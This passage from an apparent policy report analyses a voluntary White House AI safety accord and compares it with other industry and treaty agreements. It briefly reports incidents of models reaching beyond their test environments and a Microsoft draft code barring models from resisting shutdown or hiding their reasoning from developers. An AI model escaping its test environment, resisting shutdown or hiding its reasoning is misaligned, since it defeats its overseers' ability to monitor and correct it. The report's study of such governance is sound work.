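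The sentence on hacking is the closest the Accord comes to a rule about what a model may do. It followed a series of recent incidents at three of the six signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which models had reached beyond their test environments. The other layers concern who checks the company's work. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Accord does not commit companies to setting a level of risk at which they would withhold a model.

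AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, counts 308 words in the Accord and notes that it uses "should" throughout. Much will therefore depend on the standards that the signatories agree on at their regular meetings. At some point the administration also considered a more formal arrangement. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models. Such an organization would probably have needed membership rules, which an excluded company could have used or contested. The Accord's meetings have no published membership rules.

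The line about codification makes these meetings more important. AI Central argues that if legislators copy the Accord, the six companies will have written the law and will already comply with it, while smaller and open-weight developers will have to pay for committees and auditors they do not have. The argument has some force, but a law based on the Accord might cover only companies that train frontier models, which would spare most small developers. Business Standard reports that a separate executive order of the same day gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". Legislators could use that definition to decide whom a law would cover.

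At least one regulator shares the suspicion expressed in the newsletter. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, attended the lunch. According to AI Central, he has publicly described the developers' campaign for safety rules as a way to lock out competitors. A company outside the Accord that wanted to complain about the signatories' private meetings might therefore find him sympathetic.

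### Less than Amodei had proposed

The Accord includes only part of what Dario Amodei proposed in his essay earlier that month. It requires an outside auditor or evaluator, but the published descriptions include no requirement that this person work inside the company, as Amodei wanted, or see a model before release. It contains nothing about coordinating the pace of development or about other countries.

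Zuckerberg had taken a different view from Amodei. In mid-September he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The Accord fits that position, since each company checks its own models and decides whether to delay them. AI Central claims that the signatories accepted less than any of them had publicly demanded. This is true of Amodei, but Zuckerberg seems to have got roughly what he wanted.

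The text might have left out a slowdown even if someone other than Zuckerberg had drafted it. Trump had resisted new safety rules and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, so he might have refused to sign anything that limited the pace of development. Competitors might also have worried about the legal risk of agreeing on a pace. Zuckerberg's draft may have succeeded because he correctly guessed what the president and the other executives would accept.

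He described the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to". A draft meant to win the whole industry's agreement would naturally require little, like the broad but shallow treaties Barrett describes. This approach also resembles the Magdeburg experiment, in which the lowest proposal by any member became binding on all of them. Amodei still had reason to sign. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, the Accord's controls come "in addition to any other precautions", so Anthropic could make the same promises as the other five and continue to do more.

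### Microsoft and Amazon stay out

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed, even though the terms were undemanding. Neither is known to have given a reason. Microsoft had accepted both the EU Code and an American testing agreement, so it is unlikely to have declined out of a general dislike of voluntary agreements. The companies may have wanted more time, because a large company's lawyers might need more than a week to study even a single page. That is only a guess, and it would not explain why neither company had signed by December.

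Microsoft had published a draft code of conduct for its in-house AI models two weeks before the lunch. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code, dated 14 September, bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. The rule against hiding reasoning matters because developers often read a model's written reasoning to see why it did something. Nadella also welcomed "deliberate pacing" of AI development.

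None of this appears in the published accounts of the Accord. The Accord does not mention pacing or either kind of behaviour, though a company could look for both behaviours when it monitors alignment under the first layer. Both texts address models that escape human control, but the incidents of that summer explain this overlap at least as well as Microsoft's draft does.

Microsoft's draft code is a weak example of a rival code, one of the routes of influence this report describes. Microsoft published it before Zuckerberg reportedly had the idea for the Accord, so it can't have been a reply. It also covered only the conduct of Microsoft's own models and, as far as Bishop's report shows, did not invite other companies to adopt it. The code could still influence the Accord's standards if a signatory proposed the same rules at one of the meetings. Microsoft has not signed the Accord, so it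 has no seat at those meetings, but it can talk to officials through its testing agreement.

Microsoft and Amazon could have used their signatures to bargain. Zuckerberg had said that he wanted an accord for the whole industry, and their absence made headlines. But neither company publicly said what it wanted in return for signing. The convener announced the Accord without them the same day. Bargaining models predict this outcome when an agreement does not need every company and nobody expects an absence to do the signatories much harm.

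### Three methods, one company

Meta was involved in all three episodes, so its record can be used to compare lobbying, staying out and writing the text without having to account for differences between companies. The comparison is rough because the three agreements also differed.

| Method | Meta's part | What happened to the terms | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying the convener, May | Zuckerberg reportedly called Trump | The maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30 | Documents show the change; Meta denies that a call preceded the cancellation |
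| Staying out, May to June | No testing agreement while competitors signed | No known change | Little is public about the negotiations |
| Writing the text, September | Zuckerberg reportedly drafted and circulated the Accord | The whole text, after changes by others | Two news organizations, unnamed sources |

Meta had still not signed a testing agreement when the New York Times reported on its absence, seven weeks after Google, Microsoft and xAI signed. The administration responded by pressing it to join. One would expect this from a convener that wanted to test Meta's models, but there is no sign that officials offered Meta a better agreement. They could have made concessions privately.

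Writing the text gave Meta more control than either of the other methods, but Zuckerberg could hardly have used this method without signing. An executive who circulated a draft and then declined to sign it would have given everyone else a reason to decline too. He also needed an invitation to the right dinner and a president who was willing to sign. A smaller developer, or one based in China, would have had nobody to give a draft to, even if it had written a better one.

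Meta's refusal to sign earlier agreements may have helped it in September by making its support more valuable to the other executives. Because Meta had written the draft, they knew what it wanted and could expect it to sign. The evidence also fits a simpler explanation, in which Zuckerberg acted first and the others found his terms easy to accept. None of the sources Stan relays mentions Meta's past refusals as a reason anyone accepted the draft.

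### The follow-up in December

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December 2026, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that had signed it. The White House announced dates after the meeting (CNA, 2026), and the table matches them to the Accord's four layers.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Internal controls | Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
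| 1. Internal controls | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| 2. Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| 3. External auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| 4. Board committee | "Aim to" have the committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These dates made the terms somewhat stricter without changing the text. They also count against AI Central's claim that every signatory already had all four layers in place, since a company with an auditor and an internal team would not need a deadline to get them. However, some companies may only need to rename existing teams.

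Each company is to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to check the company against. The board committee may review compliance on the same day the standards are finished. An auditor hired early could help the company write better standards, but it would later be judging its own work.

The White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting. SpaceX was there because it had absorbed xAI in February, so the list matches the six original signatories and does not suggest that a seventh had joined. Microsoft and Amazon are not on it. Companies outside the Accord may have spoken to officials separately, but no one has reported that a non-signatory helped to set the dates.

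The signatories and officials also used the meeting to jointly repeat the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Companies that do not sign miss this kind of contact with officials, which may matter more to some of them than a say over auditing standards.

Non-signatories have another way to reach the same officials. On 4 October, Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, presumably the task force that met the signatories. Crowell & Moring write that it will coordinate with AI companies in general, as well as consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days. Counted from the announcement, that is 1 February 2027, the day after the signatories' deadline for their own standards.

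## Cases from other industries and one treaty

The AI agreements are at most three years old and most disputes over them are unfinished, so this section turns to older agreements, which have longer records. In the five cases below, companies or governments refused an agreement, wrote their own or walked out, and the later terms show what they got. These cases are well known partly because something dramatic happened, so they can't show how often outsiders succeed, but they are better evidence of which methods worked and why.

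### Timber companies and the Forest Stewardship Council

Environmental groups and their allies in the timber trade founded the Forest Stewardship Council in 1993. It sets principles for managing forests and accredits inspectors who check whether forests meet them. Companies can put its logo on wood from forests that pass. Many timber companies opposed the idea. In *Notes on the early years of FSC*, Synnott (2021) recalls their objections that nobody could trace wood from forest to shop and that certification threatened national sovereignty. Synnott was the Council's first executive director, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

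The American industry's trade association responded with a rival code, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative. The scheme started in 1994 and later covered more than 240 million acres in the United States and Canada, according to KSL's *Timber group updates green label forestry standards*. Researchers have disagreed about whether this competition loosened the Council's rules or tightened the rival's. It seems to have done some of both, in different parts of the rules.

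The Council made its clearest concession on its label. At first, all the wood in a labelled product had to come from certified forests. Makers of paper, particleboard and factory furniture, some of them members of the Council, complained that they could not meet this requirement. In September 1995 Synnott visited Caberboard, a Scottish factory that bought wood from hundreds of recycling schemes and thousands of separate properties. Its manager accepted that customers could ask for evidence of good forestry, but he wanted recognition for his progress while he still used uncertified wood.

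In October 1997 the Council published a rule that allowed this. Recycled material could make up to 75% of a product, and up to 30% of the new wood could be uncertified. In May 2000 the Council loosened the rule again for products made of chips and fibres. BuildingGreen's *New FSC Content Policy for Certified Wood Products* (2000) reports that only 30% of the new fibre then had to be certified, as long as certified fibre made up at least 17.5% of the whole product. The table, calculated from these limits, shows how much certified fibre a labelled product needed.

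| Recycled share of the product | Early 1996 | October 1997 | May 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 30% |
| Half | Not allowed | 35% | 17.5% |
| Three-quarters | Not allowed | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Caberboard's manager demanded a change, and the revised text went a long way towards meeting that demand. But members of the Council wanted the same change, and the Council had always meant the 100% rule to be temporary. In January 1997 its board reasoned that the rule would drive manufacturers away and give forest owners less reason to improve. This is Barrett's argument for a broad but shallow agreement, and it would have applied even without a rival scheme.

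Competition probably still played a part. *The United States' Race to Certify Sustainable Forestry* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2003; later a chapter of their book *Governing Through Markets*) found that competing for support changed both schemes. The Council tried various ways of conforming to what companies wanted, to become more than a niche label in the American market, and had trouble keeping its core members satisfied while doing so.

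The concessions also annoyed manufacturers that had already complied. Synnott writes that they had struggled to meet the earlier requirements, then saw competitors qualify with less effort after the Council relaxed some definitions in 1999. An AI convener that loosens a clause for a latecomer could expect similar complaints from early signatories. The Council later tightened the rule by raising the minimum certified content for products with mixed sources, according to the timber trade journal TTJ.

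Meanwhile, the industry's scheme became stricter. It began as about a page of principles with voluntary measures and no outside inspection. By 2002 it had a system of independent audits and a separate board on which environmental groups held a third of the seats. Cashore and colleagues count this kind of change as part of the Council's influence, because the Council changed how its competitors wrote their rules and so affected forests it never certified.

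The evidence for later years is more systematic. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares the two schemes' American rules on 48 issues between 2008 and 2016, including the size of clearcuts and logging near streams. It distinguishes the range of issues a scheme covers from how much the scheme prescribes on each, because earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions partly by measuring different things.

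The range of issues each scheme covered hardly changed, but both prescribed more over time, and the Council's rules grew faster. The Council's new requirements were more likely to cost companies money, while many of the industry scheme's additions may have benefited companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* describes the schemes as "very similar in many regards". That description fits the issues they cover better than what they require.

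On this evidence, the industry's rival code did not weaken the Council's forestry rules. But Judge-Lord and colleagues did not study audits or enforcement, where a scheme can be lenient without changing its text. They also can't always tell which scheme was reacting to the other. For example, both began to address carbon emissions in 2010, but something else may have prompted both changes.

Retailers gave the Council much of its bargaining power. B&Q, then Europe's largest chain of home improvement stores, adopted a policy in 1991 that supported certification, and other British retailers followed. In 1992 Malaysia's minister for primary industries called the planned Council "discriminatory" and "totally impractical". Seven years later he told Synnott that he welcomed working with it. Synnott heard that Malaysian timber companies had asked for the change because they needed the Council's label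 to export, though he does not vouch for the story.

British forest owners also came to accept certification. They had denied that they needed it until Poland and Sweden certified large areas of forest and British shops began selling labelled Malaysian products. The owners then spent 18 months negotiating with environmental groups, according to David Bills, the head of the Forestry Commission at the time. They had been unable to stop the Council's principles, but they got a say in how the principles would apply in Britain.

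Companies inside the Council can also influence its terms by voting. In October 2022, the Council reversed a long-standing rule against certifying plantations that had replaced natural forest. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by the campaign group Earthsight, presents the reversal as an example of the timber industry's power in the Council's votes. Pulp companies that the old rule had excluded stood to benefit, so insiders can change terms in outsiders' favour whether or not the outsiders asked.

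### What happens to public comments

The Forest Stewardship Council circulated its drafts for comment, as many standard-setters do. *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022) measures how much such comments influence standards. It compares each of 7,945 comments on eight standards, for products from farmed trout to jewellery, with the standard that followed.

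About 92% of the comments led to no visible change. Businesses submitted two-thirds of the comments whose origin was known, but the standard-setters were no more likely to act on a business's comment than on anyone else's. The content of a comment mattered more than who sent it, and requests to weaken a standard succeeded more often than requests to strengthen it. Small and medium-sized companies did somewhat better than other commenters, mostly by asking for weaker or clearer rules.

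Like the test of influence, this method can't prove that a comment caused a change, and it misses private conversations, including any that influenced the first draft. The results still suggest that an outsider who only comments publicly should expect little influence, though its odds are better if it asks for less. The companies that got the Council to change its label rule could do more than comment, because they could bring a large amount of wood into the scheme.

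### Gap, Walmart and factory safety in Bangladesh

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The next month H&M, Inditex and other retailers signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 companies eventually joined.

Gap, worried about legal liability in the United States, said it would sign at once if the parties changed one provision, on how disputes would be resolved in the courts. Walmart also declined to sign and announced its own inspections. The unions and the companies that had signed kept the provision, and in July Gap, Walmart and 15 other North American companies launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

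| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Companies and unions | Companies |
| Liability | Unions could take a company to binding arbitration, and national courts could enforce the result | Companies had obligations to one another, but unions had no right to arbitration |
| Worker representation | Companies and unions had equal seats on the steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization | Companies shared the board with outside experts; no seats reserved for unions |
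| Paying for repairs | Companies had to make sure that their factories could afford the work | Companies offered help with loans |

The difference in liability mattered in practice. In 2016 the two union federations brought arbitration cases against two companies for allegedly failing to get factories repaired on time. Both companies settled, one for $2.3 million. A union could not have brought such a case under the Alliance.

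The two agreements differed much less on engineering. Their technical staff worked with Bangladeshi engineers, the government and the International Labour Organization on common minimum standards for inspecting structures, wiring and fire safety, based on the national building code. Several hundred factories supplied companies in both groups, and it would have been impractical for their owners to strengthen the same columns to two specifications. The groups also accepted each other's inspections in many of these factories.

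Gap's refusal did not change the provision it had objected to, because the unions were parties to the agreement and had no reason to give up their main means of enforcing it. The American firms' absence also did limited damage, since Europe bought more than half of Bangladesh's garment exports and the United States less than a quarter. The shared building standards are poor evidence of American influence, because the government and the suppliers to both groups of firms would have wanted them anyway.

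But the Alliance probably made it easier for companies to refuse to join the Bangladesh Accord. They could point to their own inspections, their published results and the factories they had closed. The Chinese AI commitments could help DeepSeek in the same way.

### A cheaper way to screen DNA orders

Gene-synthesis companies make DNA to order, and a customer could in principle order part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 a trade group of mostly German companies, the International Association Synthetic Biology, was finishing a code of conduct for screening orders. Under the code, a company would compare each order with the public database of known genes, and a trained person would examine any worrying match.

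Two of the largest suppliers, Geneart in Germany and DNA2.0 in California, proposed a cheaper method. A computer would compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences, and nobody would have to judge doubtful cases. This would have saved the suppliers expert labour, which is expensive and slows delivery. It would also have missed any dangerous sequence that was not on the list, such as a gene from an organism that no government had listed.

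Stephen Maurer, a legal scholar who had worked with the association's members, says the two standards competed. Critics publicly attacked the cheaper method, he says, and large customers also mattered because they were less attracted to suppliers with a reputation for lax security. Geneart and DNA2.0 did not sign the association's code. In November 2009 they joined three other large suppliers in forming the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose own protocol included human review and comparison with the public database.

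The outsiders wrote a rival code, but its main provisions resembled those they had tried to avoid. Their consortium said its members had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. If companies with that much capacity had kept to the cheaper method, the association's members would have had to compete against it or give up their own standard.

The threat of regulation is another possible explanation. The US government published draft screening guidance the same month. The suppliers had known it was coming and may have wanted a protocol that officials would accept. Maurer's closeness to the association may also have led him to give its code more credit than others would, though the similarity of the two final texts doesn't depend on his account.

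### Banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing. Members promised to bring the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050, and to set earlier targets consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. More than 140 banks joined. Those that later left were former signatories, so they had used the agreement's benefits and knew its burdens.

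American banks won a concession while they were still members. In 2022, several reportedly threatened to leave the wider coalition to which the banking alliance belonged. The coalition required its members to take part in Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign, and the banks feared that the campaign's tougher criteria on fossil fuels would expose them to lawsuits. That October, the coalition dropped the requirement. This fits Hirschman's account of exit and voice, in which the threat of leaving can give members more influence.

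Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024. Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan had followed by early January, and large Canadian and Japanese banks left over the next few months. In April 2025 the remaining members voted for looser terms. They no longer had to align their targets with 1.5°C of warming and could aim for "well below" 2°C, and the alliance's binding guidelines became advice.

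HSBC, Barclays and UBS also left that summer. In August the alliance suspended its work while members voted on whether it should stop being a membership organization. It closed in October 2025 but left its guidance online for any bank to use.

Most of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, and none is known to have offered to stay in return for looser terms. The remaining members presumably loosened the terms to prevent more departures. The concession failed because, for American banks at least, the main problem was belonging to the group.

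Republican officials had been making membership in the alliance riskier for years. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their part in it. Republicans in Congress investigated what they called a climate cartel. Texas could deny public contracts to financial companies it judged to be boycotting the oil industry. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had used climate groups to hold down coal production. Donald Trump's election the same month made it likely that federal agencies would take the states' side.

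A hypothetical example shows why looser targets didn't help. Suppose a bank values membership at 6, meeting the original targets costs it 4, and membership exposes it to legal and political costs of 10. The bank loses 8 by staying. If the alliance relaxes the targets so they cost only 1, the bank still loses 5. Even with no targets, it would lose 4, because the legal and political costs would remain. Officials objected to competitors acting together on climate policy, however little each of them did.

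The members had other reasons to abandon the 1.5°C target. 2024 was the first calendar year in which average global temperatures exceeded that level, and most governments were moving too slowly for a bank with ordinary customers to meet the target. Some members might have voted for the change even if no American bank had left. But the vote came about three months after the last of the six American banks resigned, which suggests that the departures were the main cause.

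### The United States and the Law of the Sea

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers shipping, fishing, territorial waters and deep seabed mining. Ronald Reagan accepted most of it but opposed the mining rules, and in January 1982 he published a list of the changes he required. In April the United States voted against the text, and in December it refused to sign.

In an agreement of July 1994, negotiators replaced the rules he disliked. The agreement formally implements the convention but prevails where the two conflict.

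| Subject | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Mining companies could have to sell technology to an international mining enterprise | No compulsory sale |
| Production | A ceiling on output from the seabed | No ceiling |
| Money | Members had to help finance the enterprise's first mine | No such duty |
| Decisions | No guaranteed American seat on the governing council | A seat for the largest economy, if it joins, and more power for small groups of countries to block decisions |
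| Later changes | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest to new mining rules | That provision no longer applies |

Of the cases here, this one shows the closest match between an outsider's demands and a revised text. The American government put its objections in writing in 1982, and the 1994 agreement dealt with nearly all of them.

The convention's members needed the United States and its allies. By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified the convention, enough to bring it into force a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. They would have had to pay for the new seabed authority without the largest economies, and few had companies able to mine the deep seabed. The United States had passed its own seabed mining law in 1980 and agreed with several allies to respect one another's mining claims, so it had a tolerable alternative to joining.

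But American pressure was only one cause. Britain and West Germany had also refused to sign, and other industrial countries had signed without ratifying. Metal prices had fallen, so seabed mining looked distant and the disputed rules mattered less to their defenders. Governments had also lost much of their faith in central planning by 1990, when the UN secretary-general opened informal talks on a revision. The 1994 agreement mentions the spread of "market-oriented approaches".

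The negotiators used a separate agreement because the convention was not yet in force and its amendment rules did not yet apply. The UN General Assembly adopted the agreement with no votes against. It would take effect only after 40 countries had accepted it, including at least five developed countries with an interest in seabed mining, though the United States did not have to be one of them.

President Clinton's administration signed the 1994 agreement and sent it to the Senate with the convention. Two-thirds of senators must approve a treaty before the country can join, and the Senate has never held a final vote. Some opponents argue that no international authority should control seabed mining, an objection that no further revision could meet. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under the 1980 law, including for areas beyond any country's jurisdiction.

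The members made their concessions before the United States had committed to joining. The American officials who negotiated the changes could not bring their country into the treaty, and once the text had changed, the members had little left to offer. The convener of an AI safety agreement could face the same problem with a company whose negotiators favour signing but whose board or chief executive does not.

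### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Outsiders' market weight | Buyers' demands | Threat of law | Revision procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forests | High, as they controlled most of the wood | Large retailers wanted certified wood | Weak | Yes, and the Council used it often | Looser label; stricter rival code |
| Bangladesh | Large companies, but a minority of garment exports | Consumers and campaigners pressed the brands | American firms feared lawsuits if they signed | The parties could amend the text | Liability clause unchanged; shared building standards |
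| Gene synthesis | High | Large customers preferred careful suppliers | US guidance was on its way | The association was still drafting | Rival code moved close to the original |
| Banking | High | Little sign of pressure to stay | Legal threats against members | Members could vote on the terms | Looser terms, then closure |
| Law of the Sea | High in money and technology | None | No one could compel the United States | Unusable, so negotiators wrote a new agreement | Terms rewritten; the United States still outside |

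The outsiders' influence depended more on whether the agreement could achieve its purpose without them than on their size, as the bargaining models predict. Walmart was the world's largest retailer and got nothing from the Bangladesh Accord, while a board factory in Scotland helped to change the Council's label. The Council could not improve many forests without companies that bought from thousands of them, but European retailers could inspect their own suppliers without Gap.

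Buyers generally made the terms stricter. In forestry and gene synthesis, companies adopted stricter rules than they had first wanted because customers preferred suppliers that followed them. No comparable group of customers insisted that their bank stay in the climate alliance. Where buyers don't care which rules a supplier follows, a rival code can stay as weak as the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

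The prospect of regulation gave gene-synthesis companies reason to adopt careful screening before the government required it. The banks had reason to leave their alliance because opponents were using competition law against it. A threat of law therefore strengthens an agreement only if signing makes a company safer from that law.

Revision procedures made terms easier to change but did not determine who benefited. The Council published new versions of its label rule in 1997, 1999 and 2000, each of which made the label easier to get. The Bangladesh Accord's parties could have amended the liability clause but chose not to. Governments that wanted to revise the Law of the Sea treaty badly enough found a way around its lack of a usable procedure.

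### How far AI developers resemble these cases

Of these cases, gene synthesis is the most similar to AI. As in AI, a few technically advanced companies sell a product with many legitimate uses and some catastrophic ones. Careful screening costs money, and outsiders can't easily see how well a supplier does it. A cheaper screening standard lost out when critics and large customers objected. The equivalent in AI would be large companies or governments refusing to buy from developers that skip outside testing.

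There is little sign of such demand so far. The closest AI example is the German benchmark for public-sector models, which gives developers slight credit for signing the EU Code but is unlikely to affect many purchases. No large customer is known to have made signing the Code or the White House Accord a condition of buying, whereas B&Q's policy nearly made certification a condition of buying wood.

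AI developers share some suppliers, as the clothing companies did. The same few organizations evaluate models for several developers. If the White House Accord's signatories and a non-signatory hired the same auditor, it would have reason to use one method for both. Common testing methods could then spread to companies that reject every agreement. As with Bangladesh's building standards, that spread would be little evidence that outsiders had influenced the agreements' terms.

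The banking case applies most directly to American signatories of the EU Code, because the US government has opposed the Code just as state officials opposed the banks' climate alliance. But the banks could escape their commitments by leaving, while a developer that leaves the Code must still comply with the AI Act. The case applies less directly to the White House Accord, because the US government convened it. The Accord signatories' private meetings could still attract competition complaints, and the banks' experience suggests that weakening the Accord's standards would not remove that risk.

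Several AI developers resemble the United States in 1982 in that they have technology an agreement needs to cover and can do without the agreement's benefits. But a refusal to sign loses its value faster in AI. Seabed mining hardly advanced during the twelve years of dispute, so the mining rules were still worth rewriting in 1994. AI developers release new models every few months, and a convener that spent years revising a text to win over one company might find it no longer at the frontier.

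An outsider can also do more damage in AI than in these cases. A dangerous model from outside an AI agreement adds to everyone's risk and may trigger the signatories' competitor clauses. A clothing company outside the Bangladesh Accord did not make the signatories' factories more likely to collapse, and none of the five agreements had anything like a competitor clause.
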